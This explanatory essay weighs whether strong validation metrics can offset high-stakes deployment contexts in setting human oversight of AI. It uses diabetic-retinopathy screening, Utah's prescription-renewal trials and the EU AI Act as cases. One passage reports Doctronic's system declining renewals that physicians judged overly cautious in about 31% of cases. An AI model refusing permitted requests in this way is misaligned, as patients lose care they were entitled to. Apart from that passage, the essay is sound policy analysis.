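# Can strong validation metrics offset a high-stakes context in AI deployment, and how should borderline results be read?

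## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Before deploying an AI system, an organisation usually tests it on cases with known answers and summarises the results in a number called a validation metric, such as the share of answers that were correct. Contextual risk is a separate matter that depends on where the system will be used. It covers whom a wrong output could hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage. For example, a system that reads eye scans may score very well and still make an error that leads to a patient who is going blind being sent home.

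*Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla, 2026) describes organisations that struggle to tell whether "strong metrics can offset contextual risk" and how to interpret mixed or borderline results. Here, "offset" means to justify less oversight, which is the checking of a system by people. Oversight takes time, and in medicine it takes the time of doctors who are already scarce. If a high score makes up for a dangerous setting, the organisation can check less and serve more people, but if it doesn't, checking less exposes those people to errors that nobody will catch.

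### A worked example

To illustrate the problem, Kandikatla uses a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. The system examines photographs of the retina and picks out the patients who should see a specialist. Kandikatla invented the numbers, using published research as a guide.

| | Patient needs a specialist | Patient does not | Total |
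|---|---|---|---|
| System refers the patient | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 200 |
| System does not refer | 20 (false negatives) | 780 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Four common metrics follow from these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right: (160 + 780) / 1,000 = 94%.
- Sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the system caught: 160 / 180 = 89%.
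- Precision, the share of referrals that were warranted: 160 / 200 = 80%.
- Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the system correctly left alone: 780 / 820 = 95%. (Kandikatla does not report this one, but the counts give it.)

So a system with 94% accuracy misses 20 of the 180 patients who need care, or one in nine. Its accuracy is still high because healthy patients make up most of the sample, and even a system that referred nobody would be 82% accurate.

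The 60 errors could also be split differently, and accuracy would still be 94%. If all 60 were needless referrals, the system would catch every sick patient, but if all 60 were missed patients, its sensitivity would drop to 67%. Aggregate performance, meaning any metric averaged over all the test cases, does not show where the errors fall or how bad they are.

The 89% is also uncertain because the test included only 180 sick patients, and a different 180 would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, given the number of cases. For 160 out of 180, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 93% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would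 contain the true value.

The interval for accuracy is narrower, about 92% to 95%, because all 1,000 patients contribute to it. Sensitivity is calculated from the sick patients alone, who are few, so the metric that matters most for safety is often the least precisely estimated. A confidence interval also accounts only for random variation in which patients were sampled. If the clinic's patients differ from the test patients, the true figure at the clinic can lie well outside the interval.

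### Risk as frequency times severity

In its simplest form, risk is how often an error happens multiplied by how bad it is. Accuracy helps estimate how often errors happen, but not how bad they are.

Two systems could each get 6% of cases wrong, or 60 in every 1,000. If one sorts holiday photographs into albums, the owner moves the misfiled ones or never notices them. If the other renews prescriptions, one of its errors might be renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed. Both systems have 94% accuracy, because accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, regardless of the consequences of the errors.

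The same arithmetic applies to the eye-screening example. Suppose a missed patient is 50 times as bad as a needless referral (an arbitrary weight, chosen to show the method). Per 1,000 patients, the original system's 20 missed patients and 40 needless referrals then add up to 20 × 50 + 40 × 1 = 1,040 units of harm. The version with 60 needless referrals causes 60 units and the version with 60 missed patients causes 3,000, although all three are 94% accurate.

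A better score lowers risk by making errors less frequent, but how much less frequent they need to be depends on their severity. If a prescribing error is 1,000 times as bad as a photo-sorting error, the prescribing system needs an error rate 1,000 times smaller to carry the same risk, for example 6 in 100,000 instead of 6 in 100. The weak point of this calculation is the severity figure. Error rates can be measured by testing, but someone has to judge whether one harm is 50 or 1,000 times as bad as another, and people may reasonably refuse to put a death and many small nuisances on one scale.

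*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the severity of harm from medical advice directly, using 100 real cases in which doctors had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Among the AI systems in the main analysis, the share of cases in which the advice could have led to severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, even though models of this kind do very well on tests of medical knowledge. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, which an exam that marks each answer right or wrong can easily miss. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than inaction, which matters where the alternative to AI advice is no advice.

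The harm rate also depends on the questions. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of language models flagged 13.4% of one system's answers to clinical case questions as critically harmful, but only 2.9% of its answers to questions based on research papers. A harm rate measured on one set of questions may therefore be badly wrong for another. The researchers did not measure the answers' accuracy, so the result can't show how harm varies with accuracy.

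Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, argue that risk depends on the particular decision a system is used for, rather than on the system alone. Besides frequency and severity, they consider whether anyone can detect an error before it does harm. Human oversight is meant to provide that detection.

### Levels of oversight

The usual terms for human oversight are confusing because writers use them differently. Kandikatla sorts oversight into "human-in-command", "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop", terms that the European Commission's ethics guidelines used in 2019. Those guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, defined "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for a human who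 approves each decision, and adds "over the loop" for one who reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that writers apply "in the loop" both to a person who labels training data and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

Baum and Laux propose asking what happens if the human does nothing. If the human is a gate, no output takes effect without approval. If the human is a switch, outputs take effect by default, but the human can step in. A switch may work live, like an operator with a veto, or after the event, like an auditor reading last week's logs. The auditor can stop the next error but can no longer help a patient already harmed.

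Utah offers a concrete ladder of such levels. The state has a trial under way with Doctronic, a company whose AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
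2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal decision after the fact.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The three basic levels of oversight are approving each output, reviewing all outputs afterwards, and auditing a sample. A slight change in wording can make a large change in level easy to miss. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which is far lighter than the full review in the agreement.

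Doctronic's proposal is also a current example of Kandikatla's question. The company supported it with a strong metric: its system's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Utah still began with a doctor approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians objects to any later stage in which the system would approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It argues that a renewal often looks simpler than it is, and that the request may be when a doctor would notice a worsening condition.

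A level of oversight describes an arrangement, which may or may not work. A doctor who clicks "approve" 200 times an hour is formally a gate but may catch few errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

### Two kinds of threshold, and two kinds of unclear result

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this debate. One is the operating threshold, which applies to a single case. A screening system typically gives each image a score and refers the patient if the score reaches this cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more sick patients but also refers more healthy ones. Suppose that in the worked example a lower cut-off catches 10 of the 20 missed patients but adds 60 needless referrals. Sensitivity rises from 89% to 94%, while accuracy falls from 94% to 89%.

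An acceptance threshold, or pass mark, is the value that a metric must reach for the system as a whole before the organisation may deploy the system or reduce oversight of it. In Kandikatla's framework, which ties the level of oversight to bands of scores, accuracy or sensitivity above 90% counts as low risk. Utah wrote pass marks into an agreement with a second company, Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with that system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. They can therefore disagree with it at most four times in the first phase and nine times in the second.

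The two thresholds interact. With a pass mark of 90%, the change in operating threshold just described would raise sensitivity above the mark and lower accuracy below it. Whoever sets the operating threshold therefore has considerable influence over which tests the system passes.

A borderline result is one so close to the pass mark that its confidence interval includes the mark. The 89% sensitivity is borderline because its interval, 83% to 93%, contains the 90% mark, so the test does not show whether the true value is above or below it. Such figures are easy to misclassify. Kandikatla's own example labels the 89% "low risk", although the paper's bands class anything from 80 to 89% as medium. More testing narrows the interval, but a borderline result can remain borderline even with a much larger sample. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to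 about 87.4% to 90.3%, which still just includes the mark.

Results are mixed when some metrics, tests or groups of patients pass and others fail. The eye-screening system passes a 90% mark on accuracy but clearly fails it on precision, where even the top of the interval is about 85%. More data would make both figures more exact but would not remove the conflict, so someone has to decide whether missed patients or needless referrals matter more.

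Utah's trial has produced mixed results. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97%. When the system declined to renew and passed the request to a human, physicians agreed only 69% of the time and called the other decisions overly cautious. None of these figures would meet Legion's 98% threshold if it applied to Doctronic.

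It is harder to tell whether these figures are bad. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as much as they agreed with each other. Excess caution causes a patient some delay, which is usually less harmful than a wrong renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, reports that Doctronic itself graded the disagreements by medical risk and placed none above "minor-to-moderate". The state has since begun an independent review. In August 2026 the trial was still in its first phase.

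### Three views

When an AI system scores well but will be used in a dangerous setting, people tend to take one of three positions on oversight. The first is that measured performance should set the level of oversight, so a system with good enough metrics needs less checking. The second is that severity should set it, so people should keep checking every output, whatever the score, if a single error can do grave harm. The third is that oversight can be reduced in steps, provided that the standard of evidence for each step matches the severity of the possible harm.

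## The view that measured performance should set the level of oversight

People who want measured performance to set the level of oversight think test results are the best guide to where errors are likely, and they would concentrate checks there. If a system rarely errs, nearly every check confirms the system's conclusion and takes time the reviewing doctor could have spent with another patient.

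### The cost of checking

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) measured that lost time at an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had more patients than its specialists could see. Over 105 clinic days, 993 patients with diabetes had an AI eye exam. On 51 of those days, chosen at random, patients with a clear result could leave without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist-hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on the other days, a gain of 40%. The system cleared 331 patients, and their places went to others. The trial covered only three specialists, and some of its authors have ties to Digital Diagnostics, which developed the AI system. A clinic with empty appointment slots would presumably gain much less.

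Waiting for a human reader can also cause patients to miss treatment. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda with 275 patients whose eye photographs an AI system had flagged for referral. Of the patients who got the result at once, 51.5% attended a referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade the images. The difference was only just statistically significant.

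Human experts make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with current practice. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients, and the figures vary so much that it is hard to predict how any one clinic would perform. But it would be odd to demand near-perfection from a system when the experts it stands in for fall well short.

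Many patients see no expert at all. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. Suppose that of 100 patients who need a referral, 50 see an ophthalmologist who catches 73% of cases, or about 37 patients. An AI system with 87% sensitivity that reached all 100 would find 87, and almost three-quarters of the gain would come from reaching more people rather than from greater accuracy. If a health service holds such a system back until doctors can check every output, some patients will lose their sight undiagnosed. A comparison of the two policies should count that harm as well as the harm from cases the system misses.

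### The break-even condition

A review does good only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. The average saving from one review is therefore the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers catch, times the harm that one error does. Review pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > cost of one review.

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches half of all errors, and each error does $100,000 of harm. Review then breaks even at an error rate of 20 / (0.5 × 100,000), or 1 in 2,500.

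| Harm per error | Break-even error rate | Accuracy at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 25 | 96% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 99.96% |
| $10 million | 1 in 250,000 | 99.9996% |

If a system errs less often than the break-even rate, checking it costs more than it saves. A high score can therefore offset severity in principle, but the required score rises with severity. At $10 million per error, the break-even rate is 1 error in 250,000 cases, so a system with 99.99% accuracy errs 25 times too often to go unchecked. Showing that a system meets that break-even rate also takes a very large number of test cases.

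The cost of review should include the cost of delay. If waiting leads one patient in 100 to give up on treatment, at a loss of $10,000 each, every review costs another $100 on average. With $100,000 of harm per error, this raises the break-even error rate from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 400. At the original $20 per review, a careless reviewer who catches only a tenth of errors would raise it to 1 in 500. In that case, improving the review might be better than dropping it. The formula also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overrule a correct output.

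The relevant error rate is the rate among the outputs under review, and a single system can have different rates for different kinds of output. In the 1,000-patient example, 20 of the 800 patients whom the system did not refer were sick, or 1 in 40. Reviewing those 800 is worth the money if missing a sick patient costs more than $1,600. Of the 200 referrals, 1 in 5 was unnecessary, but the specialist will discover that anyway and the harm is small. By this reasoning, the clinic should check the patients whom the system did not refer and not spend extra effort on the referrals.

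### Kandikatla's framework

Kandikatla turns performance-based oversight into a procedure that an organisation can document and audit. The organisation measures the system on several metrics and sorts each into a low, medium or high risk band. The table shows the bands, the scores in the eye-screening example and the labels Kandikatla gives them.

| Metric | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Example score | Kandikatla's label |
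|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | above 95% | 85–94% | 80–85% | 90% | Medium |
| Accuracy | above 90% | 80–89% | 75–80% | 94% | Low |
| Precision | above 90% | 80–89% | 75–80% | 80% | Low |
| Sensitivity | above 90% | 80–89% | 75–80% | 89% | Low |
| F1 | above 0.85 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.84 | Low |
| AUC | above 0.90 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.92 | Low |

Task success is the share of tasks the system completes without failure or human help. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and AUC measures how well the system's scores separate sick patients from healthy ones across all operating thresholds.

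The organisation then combines the bands into one rating, which Kandikatla calls the metrics risk. It may take the worst band, as Kandikatla's example does, go by key metrics chosen in advance, average the results, or use another method that it documents and justifies. A low rating leads to human-on-the-loop oversight, where the system runs by itself and people rely on alerts and periodic audits. A medium rating leads to human-in-the-loop oversight, where experts review outputs during operation. A high rating leads to human-in-command oversight, where a qualified person makes the final decision, although the paper's diagram instead pairs high risk with human-in-the-loop.

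The example also departs from the bands. The 89% sensitivity, 80% precision and F1 of 0.84 all belong in the medium band, but Kandikatla labels them low risk. The overall rating is still medium, but only because of the 90% task success. If the system had completed 96% of its tasks, every label would be "low", and doctors would only occasionally monitor a system that misses one sick patient in nine. Precision of exactly 80% also falls in both the medium and high bands, so the same example could end with a human in command.

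Those slips would be easy to correct, but the treatment of severity is harder to repair. Kandikatla writes that organisations should combine the metrics risk with the system's inherent risk, meaning the danger that comes with its use, but gives no rule for combining them. The paper's conclusion even allows organisations to set oversight by either one independently. Two hospitals using the framework could therefore choose opposite levels of oversight for the same system, one based on its good metrics and the other on the danger to patients. The framework doesn't settle whether strong metrics can offset contextual risk, which is one of the questions Kandikatla set out to answer.

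Kandikatla does advise organisations to adjust the bands to the consequences of errors, and the break-even condition gives a rough idea of how large the adjustment might be. A system just above the 90% accuracy mark gets almost one case in ten wrong. At that rate, a $20 review that catches half of all errors is worth its cost once an error does more than about $400 of harm. The default bands might be adequate for sorting routine paperwork, but hardly for deciding who sees an eye specialist.

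### Earned autonomy

IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) sets out a stricter scheme. IDC is a market research company. It offers the scheme as advice to businesses and reports no test of it. Under the scheme, a business may let an AI system work alone on an activity only if:

- the system has stayed above the accuracy thresholds for that activity;
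- the record covers a statistically significant volume of real transactions;
- staff have not had to correct any output with high or critical severity during the measurement period;
- the audit trail is complete;
- every output comes with a rationale and a confidence indicator that reviewers can evaluate;
- the permission covers only the activity measured.

IDC suggests that human review of a system that rates supplier risk can end once staff agree with at least 98% of its ratings and have made no high-severity corrections.

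IDC's approach improves on Kandikatla's bands in two ways. The evidence has to come from the organisation's own operations, so a vendor's benchmark results don't count. A single severe error that staff correct also blocks autonomy, however good the average. IDC gives the example of a system that processed 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days. Staff changed 15 of them, all low in value, for an agreement rate of 98.8%.

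Both measures depend on people noticing errors. If a clerk approves a wrong output, it goes into the record as agreement, and a severe error that everyone misses leaves the count of severe corrections at zero. A team that approved every output without reading it would have a perfect record. The organisation could guard against this by checking a sample of outputs against independently established answers, but IDC's six conditions do not require it.

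### IDx-DR

IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, is the clearest real case of a regulator removing a human check based on test results. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for use without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine to receive such permission.

The evidence came from the 2018 trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, but the researchers fixed the software and the endpoints in advance, with input from the FDA, and an outside contractor kept the company away from the system and its results until the data were final. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers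 then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without knowing the system's result. The system had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend that an eye doctor evaluate the patient.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Endpoint | Rate that the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% | 75% |
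| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

These figures come from the 819 participants with usable results. The system caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. (The percentages in the table differ slightly from these counts because of statistical adjustments, mainly for the extra high-risk patients whom the researchers recruited partway through.)

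Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded both endpoints. For specificity, the whole interval is above 82.5%. For sensitivity, the estimate is above 85% but the interval starts at 81.8%, so the result is borderline against that endpoint. The formal test used lower thresholds, and the trial ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. When the researchers assumed the worst about 40 participants who lacked an expert grade, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. That interval is still above 75%, but it is entirely below 85%.

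Most of the 25 patients the system missed had less advanced disease. It caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. When the readers also used a scan that reveals swelling invisible in many photographs, they identified 51 patients with vision-threatening disease, of whom the system had caught 47. The other four were among the 581 patients it cleared. Counting only those four, a review that costs $20 per cleared patient and catches half of all errors would pay for itself if missing such a patient cost more than about $5,800.

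IDx-DR's sensitivity falls in Kandikatla's medium-risk band, and its precision of 73% (173 of the 238 patients it flagged) falls below even the high-risk band. The worst-case rule would therefore require close human control of a system that the FDA allowed to work without it. The FDA had good reason to worry less about precision, because a false alarm sends the patient to an eye exam, which guidelines recommend every year for people with diabetes anyway.

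The FDA did not rely on the score alone when it considered missed patients. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a reprint of the agency's decision summary, gives its reasoning. The agency thought that high accuracy made misses unlikely, but also that retinopathy progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch what an earlier one missed. The instructions follow from this:

- After a negative result, the patient should come back for another screening in 12 months.
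- If the system gives no result, the clinic should repeat the test or refer the patient.
- Patients should still see an eye-care professional about other diseases, since the system detects only retinopathy.

The system also may not be used on some of the patients for whom a miss would be most dangerous. I.M. Matters' *First AI device approved to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018) lists the excluded groups as people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and those with a history of certain eye treatments or severe retinopathy. Clinics may use only one model of camera. The federal rules for devices of this type, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, require developers to test under the expected conditions of use, give a confidence interval for every performance metric and provide a training programme for taking the images.

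These conditions reduce the harm that one error can do, so the system can be used with a lower score. A sensitivity of 87% would be far too low for a disease that blinds people within days. The FDA also removed less oversight than the word "autonomous" suggests, because an eye specialist should still examine every patient with a positive result, and only negative results go without a human reading. IDx-DR therefore supports performance-based oversight where a clinic can catch errors later, but it is weak evidence for uses where the first error can't be undone.

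Its record since 2018 is mixed. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, and it accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians. But permission to drop the human reader has not been enough to make AI screening common. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had any AI-based eye screening from 2019 to 2023.

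When clinics do offer the exam on the spot, far more patients complete it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI exam during a diabetes visit or to a referral elsewhere. All 81 in the AI group completed the exam, against 18 of 82 in the referral group (22%). All of these patients were younger than the FDA's minimum age of 22, and some of the authors again have ties to Digital Diagnostics. The AI group also got both a camera in the clinic and an automated reading, so the trial cannot separate their effects. A clinic could take the photographs on the spot and send them to a human reader, and Wolf and colleagues call for a comparison with programmes that do this. Only 16 of the 25 patients with a positive AI result saw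 an eye-care provider within six months.

The system performed much worse at a German diabetes hospital that used it under different conditions. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 inpatients without using eye drops to widen the pupils or letting staff retake poor photographs. In the American trial, 24% of participants had needed the drops. The German group also included patients with known eye disease, whom the US instructions exclude. IDx-DR produced a result for only 63% of the patients. Among those whom an ophthalmologist also examined, it rated the disease as too mild in 4.8% of cases and too severe in 41.0%. Only two patients with severe retinopathy received too mild a rating, so the system mostly erred on the safe side, but Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise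 it. The 37% of patients without a result would still need a human examination, which removes much of the saving that autonomy was meant to bring.

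## The view that severity should set the level of oversight, whatever the score

People who want severity to set the level of oversight accept that a well-tested system makes few errors, but they worry that a single error can still kill someone or take away their liberty. The American College of Physicians takes roughly this position on a trial of AI prescription renewals, and Utah's medical board has protested against the trial.

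The European Union's AI Act puts much of this view into law. It came into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk".

### How the AI Act decides which systems are high-risk

The classification rule, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces in full, gives two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI systems that are, or are safety components of, products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body under EU law. An eye-screening system like IDx-DR would normally qualify this way, as a medical device. The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

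For the listed uses, classification starts with what the provider intends the system to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, call this the "only relevant determinant". Two systems for ranking job applicants are therefore both high-risk, even if one gets 1% of cases wrong and the other 30%. Promising that a recruiter will look at every ranking doesn't change the classification either, because the system is still intended to rank applicants.

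Providers can't easily avoid the high-risk classification by defining a system's purpose narrowly. The European Commission would determine the intended purpose from the sales material and technical documentation as well as the instructions. An assistant marketed for any task would be high-risk unless the company consistently excluded the listed uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicted it.

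There is an exception, in Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must show that the system does one of four limited jobs (the examples follow the Act's preamble):

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a document;
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the human assessment;
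- preparing material for an assessment, such as translating it.

A system that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their work performance or reliability, can never qualify for the exception. The four conditions concern how far the output shapes the decision, not how often the output is right. A tool that ranks applicants stays in the category even at 99.9% accuracy, while one that sorts application forms by type may leave it even with a mediocre score.

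One objection is that broad categories include harmless uses. For example, the European Commission lists the use of face and voice recognition to find public figures in broadcasters' archives as high-risk. Mislabelling a politician in old footage is embarrassing, but it seems unlikely to cause serious harm.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component" because the old definition risked covering too many systems. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The definition still depends on what happens if a system fails, regardless of its accuracy.

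Setting oversight by severity has practical advantages. An authority can apply a list of uses before any test results exist, and a provider can't avoid oversight by choosing a metric that makes its system look good. The mislabelled risk bands in Kandikatla's own example show how easily self-assessment by score can go wrong. However, some harmless systems will face heavy duties until somebody changes the list.

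### Accuracy and oversight as separate duties

Providers of high-risk systems must meet a set of requirements that lists accuracy and human oversight separately. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a pass mark, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

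The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider who declares 99.9% accuracy has done part of what Article 15 requires but nothing towards Article 14. Nor does a hospital make an inaccurate system accurate enough by assigning a doctor to watch it.

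The EU AI Act treats accuracy and oversight as separate requirements, but it does not go as far as letting severity alone set the level of oversight. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A provider could reasonably argue that fewer errors mean a lower probability of harm and therefore justify lighter oversight. Article 14 also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. On this reading, a strong score can reduce the amount of oversight but cannot remove the duty to provide it.

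The Act also does not generally require what Baum and Laux call a gate, where a person must approve every output. A switch, meaning someone who can step in, is usually enough. A European clinic could probably use IDx-DR much as American clinics do, with nobody reading the negative results, if trained staff monitored the system and could stop using it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left the text of Articles 14 and 15 unchanged. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month. That standard covers quality management, so providers still have no harmonised standard for what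 accuracy is "appropriate".

### The two-person check

The Act does require a gate for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), a copy of the Act's list, shows that the category excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A border system that compares a traveller with their own passport photograph therefore doesn't need this confirmation.

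*Recital 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites the "significant consequences" for a person whom the system wrongly identifies as the reason. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, five of whom are wanted. The system recognises all five and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others, or about ten people. It classifies roughly 99.99% of people correctly, yet ten of its 15 matches are wrong. If the police acted on every match, they would stop two innocent people for each wanted one.

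Supporters of performance-based oversight would also want the matches checked here, since precision is only 33% and there are just 15 of them. If the technology improved to one false match in 10 million, only about one match in 500 would be wrong, and these supporters might drop the second reviewer or both. The Act would still require two reviewers, however accurate the system was.

EU or national law may, however, exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check if it considers the check disproportionate. These authorities can arrest or deport someone after a false match. A broadcaster labelling archive footage has no such exemption, so, read literally, the rule requires two people to confirm each identification before the broadcaster uses it. The recital makes this slightly easier, since one of the two may be the system's operator and an automatic log of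 both confirmations can be enough. But a rule based on severity should be strictest for the police, and lawmakers made this one easiest to waive for them.

### Automated decisions and aircraft software

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), follows a similar logic. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

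Accuracy is not one of the three exceptions, so a bank with a nearly perfect credit model still has to meet one of them. It can qualify through consent even if its model is poor. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The European Commission has proposed loosening this rule in a package separate from the AI Act amendments. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

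Civil aviation takes a similar approach to software. Under DO-178C, the main standard, engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed. The worst consequence determines the assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

| Level | Worst consequence of failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
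| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The objectives include tracing each requirement to code and tests, and at the top levels independent reviewers must confirm many of them. Developers can't get flight-control software moved from level A to level C by showing good test results. They may be able to get a lower level by changing the aircraft's design, for instance by adding an independent backup, so that a software failure no longer leads to a crash.

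Aviation is a good precedent for demanding more evidence when failure would be worse, but a poor one for requiring a human to check every dangerous output. Severity decides how closely people scrutinise the software before it flies, and after that the software largely runs on its own. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces many times a second, and nobody approves each movement.

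### Scores at the extreme

Defenders of the severity view give three reasons for it. One is that test scores can't be trusted where errors are rare and severe, and it is the only one that better metrics could address.

Suppose testing has shown only that a system makes a fatal error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. In the earlier example, where each such error does $10 million of harm, the break-even rate for unchecked use was 1 in 250,000. The test results are consistent with a true rate of nearly 250 times that or well below it, so an organisation that removes the check is relying on an error rate that nobody has measured.

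Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so DO-178C doesn't treat an assurance level as a measured failure rate.

Nobody has tested doctors or pilots to this standard either, but they differ from one another, unlike copies of a model. If 500 clinics use the same system, a flaw in it can harm patients at all of them before anyone notices, whereas 500 doctors are unlikely to share the same blind spot. A new system also lacks the long record of failures that exists for human experts.

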